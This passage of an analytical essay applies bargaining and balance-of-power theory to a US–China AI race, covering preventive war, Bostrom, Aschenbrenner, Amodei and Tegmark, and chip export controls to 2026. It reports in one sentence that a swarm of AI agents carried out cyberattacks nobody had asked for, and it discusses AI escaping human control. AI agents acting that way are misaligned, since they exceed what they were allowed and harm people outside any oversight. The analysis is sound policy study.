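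Real governments do not have a table of payoffs, and they may not value their survival as one prize among others. Fearon's model also treats each state as a single person and assumes that everyone agrees about the coming shift. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a more recent model in which states are unsure whether their interests conflict. A declining state can respond with limited containment, which makes it harder for an aggressive rising state to feign friendliness. The rising state's cooperation then reveals enough about its aims to prevent war, even when the shift is large. If that is right, a rival of the state leading in AI would have an alternative to attacking, provided it had time to observe the leading state's behaviour.

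A rising state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European great powers did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. In AI, the equivalent might be sharing chips or models. Sharing would give rivals less reason to attack, but a state that shared enough to reassure them might no longer be dominant.

### Declining states in history

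The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that major wars typically come from states that have great military power but expect a deep and unavoidable decline. In his account, German leaders chose war in 1914 because they expected Russia to overtake them. He added that when there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival, because it has only one opponent to defeat.

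Copeland's argument implies that either the leader or the laggard in AI might attack, because each could believe that it was the one in decline. The United States would fit his description if it saw its lead disappearing, as it did when American officials discussed preventive war during and after the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. China would fit it if it thought that America's larger supply of chips was about to make the gap permanent.

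The collapse of the Soviet Union is hard for the theory to explain. Between 1985 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then broke up, yet it did not attack the United States to prevent this. Its leaders' choices and internal politics mattered, but the bargaining model suggests two further reasons. A war would have been ruinously destructive. Nuclear weapons also protected the country from conquest however weak its economy became, so waiting was less dangerous than it would have been for Germany in 1914. An AI system that could defeat those weapons would remove the second reason and perhaps the first.

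### When a rival may be arming in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power result from states' decisions to invest in military strength, such as by building a nuclear bomb, and that rivals can respond to those decisions. If rivals can see a state's investments perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing, and there is peace.

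A state may hope to arm in secret, so that its rivals learn of a weapon only once it is finished. Its rivals know that it may be tempted to do so, and they may attack on suspicion alone. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because it suspected that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and later found that the programmes were inactive.

A threatened state might need little evidence that its rival is arming before it attacks. Suppose attacking is worth 3 to the state, while waiting is worth 4 if the rival is not arming and 1 if it is. Attacking is the better choice once the state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival is arming. If it attacked at exactly that level of suspicion, the rival would not be arming two times out of three.

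AI programmes invite this kind of suspicion because satellites cannot show what is being trained in a data centre. A leader that hid its best systems to prevent copying would also leave its rivals unsure what it had. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, concealment might protect a project that nobody suspected, but would increase the danger once rivals did suspect it.

Openness also poses a problem for a state that wants AI dominance. In the peaceful case that Debs and Monteiro describe, the threat of attack deters the state from building the weapon. If the same happened with AI, there would be peace, but the state would not gain dominance. The threat might also work less well against AI than against a weapons programme, because private companies build most AI to make money and would have to give up that income to reassure a foreign government.

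### How other states treat one that is already dominant

The bargaining model mainly concerns the period while power is shifting. Political scientists have a separate debate about what happens after one state has pulled far ahead. They disagree about whether a "unipolar" world, one with a single great power, is stable and whether it is peaceful.

Balance-of-power theory holds that states resist any power strong enough to threaten them, by arming or forming alliances. After the Soviet collapse, Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* that other powers, alone or together, would bring American power into balance. John Mearsheimer, also a realist, argues that great powers seek dominance because it is the best guarantee of survival, and try to prevent others from achieving it. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz considered whether democracy,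 trade or international institutions had changed this behaviour, and found no evidence that they had led states to put international concerns above national interests.

By contrast, Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American power was so great that resisting it had become hopeless, so other states would do better to cooperate. No state could adopt a policy that depended on defeating the United States, and the United States could use its position to calm quarrels between others. He saw an American withdrawal from world affairs as the main threat to this arrangement.

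Events after 1991 supported Wohlforth at first. No coalition of great powers formed to fight the United States, although by 2010 it accounted for nearly half the world's military spending. The later evidence is less clear. China built up its forces and its technology, but *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), by Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, still placed the United States well above it. A critic replied in *The Long Unipolar Moment* (2023) that American power could not be so overwhelming if China was already balancing against it. Waltz may have been right about the direction of events but expected them to happen too soon.

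In either case, states mostly resisted by building up their own power. China did not attack the United States to end its dominance. Balance-of-power theory therefore better supports the claim that rivals will insist on having their own advanced AI than the claim that they will go to war to stop someone else's. Wohlforth's argument also applies poorly to the present lead in AI. In 1999 he expected no state to match American power for many decades, whereas a rival three months behind in AI has little reason to give up. A very large and lasting gap in computing power might eventually discourage a rival.

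Dominance may also bring wars with weaker states. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that great powers do not fight each other in a unipolar world. This is partly true by definition, since such a world has only one great power, but the United States also fought no war with Russia or China in the two decades he studied. It did fight in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

Monteiro calculates the share of years that great powers spent in wars between states:

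| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% |

The last figure represents 13 years of war out of 22, 11 of them in Afghanistan and Iraq. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the periods because there were about six great powers at a time before 1945. Some could be at peace while others fought, so the share of years with at least one of them at war was probably well above 18%. The figures are stronger evidence that American dominance was not peaceful than that it was three times as warlike as other arrangements.

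Besides citing figures, Monteiro points out that during the Cold War, a small state in dispute with one superpower could turn to the other for protection. A state in dispute with the only superpower has no such protector, so it may try to build nuclear weapons instead, and the superpower may attack to stop it. A state that dominated AI might therefore avoid war with China and still fight smaller countries that refused its terms or tried to develop powerful systems of their own.

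In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that American dominance could last in a world with nuclear weapons, but would bring frequent conflict. He adds that the United States can keep its position only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. A leader that stopped others from building advanced AI would be doing the reverse, because AI may be one of the main sources of that growth.

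His theory also stops applying if the dominant state becomes able to destroy every other state's nuclear forces in a first strike. He writes that hegemony might then replace the present system of independent states. The peace between the United States and other nuclear powers after 1991 is therefore evidence about dominance when the strongest rivals can still retaliate, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would call subnuclear dominance. None of the cases these theories cover involves a strategic monopoly.

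## The case for winning the AI race without a war, 2014 to 2024

No state has ever held a strategic monopoly, so anyone who expects AI to create one has to reason about how it would happen. Nick Bostrom did this at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked when one project would get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it would then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker. A singleton could be a dictatorship, an AI or a democratic world government, as long as nobody could challenge it.

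Bostrom's answer depends on the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He described its speed with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is how much skilled effort goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. At first, people supply the effort. Once the AI does most of the research on itself, progress accelerates unless the remaining problems get harder just as quickly.

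Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between the first project and the second. If the gap is three months and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has superintelligence before the runner-up has started its own takeoff. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects go through nearly all of it at the same time, and the runner-up has plenty of time to copy the leader. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of days or weeks would probably leave one project in front, that a takeoff of decades would leave several, and that one lasting months or a few years could go either way.

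He favoured international collaboration and did not recommend that any state try to win this way. He warned that a country falling behind might attack in desperation, or that the leader might strike first because it expected such an attack. He also gave reasons why a government with a decisive advantage might not use it, such as caution, internal disagreement and doubt about whether it would work.

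### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the argument about speed into a policy for the United States in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected that by about 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. A laboratory could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make ten years of algorithmic progress within a year and so produce superintelligence. The country that owned it would then use it to develop weapons, and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

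Aschenbrenner concluded that a lead of one to three years could be militarily decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the takeoff were very fast. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

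The United States would have to protect its lead to win without a war. Aschenbrenner thought China could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than America, and steal algorithms or trained models from badly guarded American laboratories. He therefore wanted the laboratories locked down at once.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. America and its allies would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to agree because it will know it cannot win. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered states help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb. American military power supported that regime. He thinks a treaty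 signed any earlier would fail, because if a few months' lead decides everything, a signatory could win by secretly starting a crash programme.

This offer is hard to time. China may still hope to win if the offer comes early, but if it comes late, China will have spent months watching a rival become able to disarm it, and a preventive attack would be at its most tempting. Nothing would then hold the United States to its promise of non-interference, which is the commitment problem again. Aschenbrenner wants the offer partly to head off "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, expects strong incentives for first strikes, and sees a real chance that the contest will end during a world war. He calls a large American lead "probably the safest path", which is a weaker claim than saying it would avoid war.

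### A coalition of democracies and a new Manhattan Project

Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a plan with more room for bargaining in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until it was in their interest to "give up competing with democracies" and accept the same bargain. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Cold War ended.

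Amodei's coalition would make its offer to a widening group of countries, while Aschenbrenner would make one deal with America's adversaries at the end. The advantage of the gradual approach is that China could watch how the coalition treated smaller members before relying on the same promises. But while Aschenbrenner would leave China's government alone, Amodei also wanted to use AI to defeat censorship in authoritarian countries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* explains that this would help to democratise those countries. China's leaders could take that as a plan to remove them from power.

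In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme its first recommendation to Congress. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies the Pentagon's top priority rating, so that manufacturers would fill those orders before others. The recommendation did not cover how China might react or what the United States might offer it.

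### How these plans are supposed to avoid a war

The plans rely on different mixtures of speed, secrecy, intimidation and shared benefits. Speed is supposed to leave no time for a war. If the takeoff lasts only weeks, a rival may not realise that it has lost until it is too late to act. This assumes that the rival either does not see the takeoff coming or cannot decide what to do in time. In the bargaining model of war, however, fast shifts in power are the most dangerous. Speed helps only if the shift is over before the rival can respond, and the data centres needed for the takeoff take years to build, during which satellites can see them.

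Secrecy would stop rivals from copying the leader's work and hide how close the leader was to success. The strategy would fail if a rival's spies discovered the work, or if the rival attacked on suspicion alone, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily infiltrate them. A government programme would also be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was, because Congress would debate its budget.

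A leading state that relied on intimidation would have to persuade its rival that resistance was hopeless. The rival would also have to believe that it would survive giving in, because a government that expects destruction either way loses little by fighting. Intimidation is hard to combine with secrecy. A rival can't fear a drone swarm it doesn't know about, but demonstrating the swarm would warn the rival and show it what to copy.

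Sharing the benefits of AI would give rivals a reason to accept second place. This would work if they care more about wealth and medicine than about having their own advanced AI, and if they trust the leader to keep supplying them. Brazil or Indonesia might accept such terms. China would depend on its main rival for the technology behind its economy and army, so it would need much more trust or a much better offer.

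### Objections and replies

Tegmark objected that the race would end badly even if China never attacked. He thinks companies will learn to build AGI before anyone learns to control it, so the country that won the race would lose control of its own AI. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but he calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. He concludes that no country should take part.

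An example shows what this conclusion requires. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, being dominated at −50 and a loss of control over AI at −1,000. If both states race, each is equally likely to win, and whoever wins has a 20% chance of losing control. If neither races, each gets 0. The first state's expected results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −240 |
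| **State races** | −120 | −180 |

The state does better to match its rival, whether that means racing or holding back. It therefore needs an agreement, or at least good information about what its rival is doing. A reader similarly replied to Tegmark that the only winning move is "agreement". If the chance of losing control were below about 9%, the state would do better to race regardless of what its rival did. But Tegmark expects competitors to cut corners on safety. If a second racer raised the chance of losing control from 20% to 26%, the state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

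Tegmark says that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree AI could escape human control but predict that they will keep control of it themselves. Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead allows a country to be cautious. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, whereas one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". This is a good reply if the lead is large, but the present gap is only about three months. Another of Tegmark's readers thought the disagreement was really about whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

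Tegmark proposed that countries develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, under national safety standards like those for medicines. Companies would not be allowed to build AGI until they could show, with numbers, that it was safe. He expected the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then to strong-arm other countries into following. His plan would avoid a contest for dominance between the two strongest states, but it would still involve them coercing other countries.

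The Gulf War comparison has other weaknesses. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking the loss of an American city. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could disable nuclear forces too, but this is one of the least certain steps in his argument. The war is also a strange model for peaceful supremacy, because Iraq had months of warning and a United Nations deadline for leaving Kuwait, and it fought anyway. The 100-hour ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing. Technology may not have been decisive by itself. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that coalition losses were so low because the coalition used advanced weapons against badly prepared Iraqi troops, and that a more skilled enemy would have suffered less.

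### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the first half of 2026, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition whose members would share chips, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China could join only by changing how it governs. The coalition would try to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments that stayed outside. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a system excluding much of the world will struggle to verify compliance or win legitimacy, even though a biological weapon or a runaway AI would threaten members and non-members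 alike.

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. But he wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. If they slowed further, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and be able "to militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In November, he again rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

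The lead may be too short for this plan. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but a three-month lead would allow a slowdown of only about three months. To slow down for longer, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too, and Amodei wants to try both. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" and called for continued limits on chip sales to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

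The aims of winning the AI race and avoiding a war conflict. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) cites the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who complained that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing would be what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

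## Chip export controls and China's response, 2022 to 2026

Since 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI and the machines used to make those chips. These controls are the clearest attempt by one state to hold back another's advanced AI.

### How the controls work

A company that wants to export a controlled chip must apply to BIS for a licence. For China, officials have mostly applied a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. The controls also apply outside the United States. They cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, for example, because the factories there use American technology.

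BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Without the multiplication, a chip could get a higher rating just by working on shorter, less precise numbers.

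The 2022 rule covered chips with a performance rating of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, rated 4,992, met both tests. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it was legal to sell there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the data-exchange test.

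The most important chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the first Trump administration got the Netherlands to keep them out of China. So Chinese factories have to print their best chips with older machines, in several passes. Chan told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that this ruins many of the chips and makes the rest expensive. The October 2023 rules covered more types of equipment. They also extended the licence requirement to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that machines are a better target than chips, because chip controls limit what China can buy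 today, while equipment controls limit what it can produce for years (CNAS, *Sharper*, 2026).

### Reversals, and the rule of November 2026

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

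In April 2025 the new administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to export a much better chip, the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. Officials would now judge each application on its merits for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits. A company could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test each batch. According to CNAS, the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds.

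A Chinese company could also train a model on chips that never entered China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The abandoned Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did. But a Chinese company could still rent computing time in a data centre that someone else owned.

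On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule to stop this. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports a threshold of 12 million TPP for some kinds of access. That equals about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass them on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves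 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The administration was divided over the rule. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, describes a Commerce Department that resisted new restrictions while the Treasury and State Departments pushed for them. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but Commerce has to enforce it. Trump defended an earlier delay in acting against a suspected chip smuggler by saying "you could have a blow-up with China". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the first good-faith effort in a year and a half to close loopholes. Over four years, Washington tightened, relaxed and often failed to enforce its controls, so their results are less useful for judging what a determined attempt to stop Chinese AI would achieve.

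### How China has responded

China has restricted exports of minerals that it controls and that other countries find hard to replace. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles.

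In October 2025 China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. After Trump and Xi met three weeks later, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China had won a concession on export controls by economic means alone. The two governments were still arguing about rare earths at the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

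Beijing also restricts exports of Chinese AI. Zhang (2026) describes how Beijing intervened in the sale of Manus, a Chinese-founded company whose AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. Officials decided that some of Manus's technology was sensitive enough to need approval before leaving China.

China is also replacing American chips. Chan reports that domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. These figures overstate China's progress, because limits on Nvidia's sales would have raised the domestic share even if Chinese production had stayed flat. Production plans are a better measure. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds together, which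 uses more electricity. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

Some companies have evaded the controls. Johnson links Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to $12 billion of Nvidia chip deals, and American investigators have been examining since 2024 whether some of the chips went to China. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race* repeats an insider's claim that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek secretly had access to 50,000 H100 chips. Nvidia disputes this. Chinese laboratories also use distillation, which means training their models on a better model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese laboratories' progress, because they have also published innovations that American researchers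 recognise.

Most leading Chinese laboratories release their models as open weights. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) calls it the largest model that anyone can download. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese state media present this openness as proof that China "does not pursue technological blockades". Open models would also make it hard for the United States to impose terms on Indonesia or Brazil by threatening to withhold its AI, if those countries could download for free a model a few months behind America's. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University predicts that an American ban on Chinese models would turn China's effort to catch up into what Cai thinks Washington fears most, a contest over whose open models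 the world uses.

### Which of these measures count as conflict

The American controls are economic coercion, the mildest level of conflict. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who used the same term and also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction". An American official could reasonably defend the 2022 rule by saying that any country may decline to sell its own products. That defence is weaker for the November 2026 rule, which requires a Malaysian data centre to get Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer. China's ban on mineral exports to the United States was also economic coercion.

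Building domestic chips and giving away models are ordinary competition. Smuggling breaks American law, but it is a conflict between states only if the Chinese government organises or protects it. Distillation is closer to industrial espionage, but it is not sabotage because it copies a model without damaging it.

None of these responses involved violence. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the November rule. But the Shenzhen summit went ahead on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and the two leaders agreed to keep their trade truce. This is good evidence that a nuclear-armed rival can tolerate partial controls for years without using force. It is weaker evidence of how a rival would respond to fully effective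 controls, because China has stayed near the front of AI development throughout.

### How much the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls, and analysts who look at different results reach different conclusions. Chan finds that the controls have slowed China in the near term by making large-scale computing harder to get. Cai says they have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. Both can be right, since China has far less computing power but its models are only about three months behind the frontier.

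China's chip shortage is also partly due to its companies having less money to spend than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without the controls, Alibaba could have bought better chips for its money, but it would still have had fewer than its American competitors.

Estimates of China's shortage of computing power differ widely. King's College London gives China 400,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the summer of 2025, against 39.7 million for the United States, and blames the export ban. The American figure is half the world's total, so China would have about 0.5%. Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch AI put China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10%, twenty times as much. The lower figure is hard to believe, because it would mean China had only a third of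 India's capacity. The chips that Epoch AI estimates are at Horinger alone would also supply about 80,000 petaflops at the precision commonly used for training, a fifth of the supposed national total.

Analysts also disagree about the controls' long-term effects. Chan argues that they shocked Chinese leaders into a national effort to build the entire chip supply chain at home, and so may eventually speed up Chinese chipmaking. Factories linked to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Cai, who is less confident, expects higher costs first and domestic substitutes later. She warns that the pressure could entrench China's lag if Chinese companies only duplicate one another's inferior products.

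If Chan is right, American leverage over chips will shrink as China replaces them, much as the atomic monopoly did after 1945. The United States would then have a reason to use that leverage soon, either to slow China or to bargain for an agreement. If American pressure instead entrenches the gap between the two countries, the United States could wait, but China might come to see itself as the state in permanent decline.

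### What each side says about dominance

American leaders have wanted more than a narrow lead since before the controls began. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In May 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance called AI an "arms race" with China, and Trump said that a deal with the United Arab Emirates would ensure American "dominance in AI", according to The Straits Times (2025). The White House subtitled its AI plan that July "Winning the Race". A year later Trump told reporters that "America's goal must be to dominate the future" and that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period" (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*).

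Companies helped spread this language. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir: "We have to dominate and set the rule of law." Palantir and Scale AI, another contractor, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won lucrative defence contracts.

In American speeches, "dominance" often means little more than being first. The January 2026 rule fits that meaning, since it was meant to preserve American "technological superiority" while letting China buy good chips. The November rule goes further, with the stated purpose of undermining Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). It is an attempt to hold back China's work on the most advanced AI, although it does not prevent China from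 doing that work on its own chips.

Chinese leaders reject dominance of AI by any country. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Gulf Times translation, *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*, 2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and warned against creating "new historical injustices" (Ma, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, 2026). In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again". He acknowledged that he was describing Chinese motives as an outsider (*What the West misses when it judges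 China's dogged AI pursuit*, 2026).

The most direct Chinese statement came from Victor Gao, a vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, who does not speak for the government. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said at the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia, in remarks published in September 2026. The South China Morning Post reported the remark, and *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) relays it. Gao thought open-source AI and China's hold on rare earths could stop Washington from turning its AI into weapons, and he did not threaten an attack.

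These statements are good evidence that China would refuse to go without advanced AI of its own, but not that it would go to war over an American lead. A government might keep quiet about plans to fight, or try to sound determined without having any.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, research and public services, and that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes this, and robotics is a priority of the five-year plan. In Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong similarly contrasts China's practical adoption of AI with America's pursuit of AGI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends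 in AI* says that Chinese leaders are also open to sharing what they learn.

After Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 to China in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. This also suggests that Beijing expects a long competition, in which protecting its own chipmakers is worth letting its laboratories fall further behind for a while. If it expected superintelligence within two or three years, it would probably have taken every chip it could get.

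However, China's focus on efficient models and practical uses may not mean that it has chosen not to race. Its shortage of chips would push it in that direction whatever its leaders wanted, and Chan lists this constraint among the causes of China's strategy. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. Cai rejects the idea that America works on the frontier while China works on applications, and says that "valuing application does not mean abandoning frontier innovation". China's armed forces have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Beijing's view may also be changing, since Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and that both had "a strong interest" in it.

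If China is not racing to build superintelligence, the United States has a better chance of getting far ahead before Beijing treats the American lead as an emergency. But China could still resist a state that tries to deny it advanced AI. It began its serious push to make its own chips only after the United States restricted sales, so a stricter attempt to hold it back could create the competitor that American strategists already believe they face.

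## The argument that a bid for dominance invites attack, from December 2024

China has responded to American export controls without using force, but Katzke and Futerman warned in *The Manhattan Trap* in December 2024 that it might use force against a project that threatened to disarm it. A month earlier, a congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

Their argument is an internal critique. They take two beliefs from people who want the United States to race and work out what follows. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and put their own survival first. They do not try to show that superintelligence is coming or that it would decide a war. Anyone who rejects the belief in a decisive advantage can ignore the warning, but also gives up the main reason for racing. As *Against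 racing to AGI* (2025) puts it, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if AI brings no such advantage.

### Attacking before the project is finished

Nuclear weapons protect weaker states because even the winner of a nuclear war would suffer terribly. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. In a joint statement in 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to favour weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to launch one. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists also count on both sides remaining vulnerable. If the United States had a superintelligence that could find and destroy China's missiles, only China would remain vulnerable.

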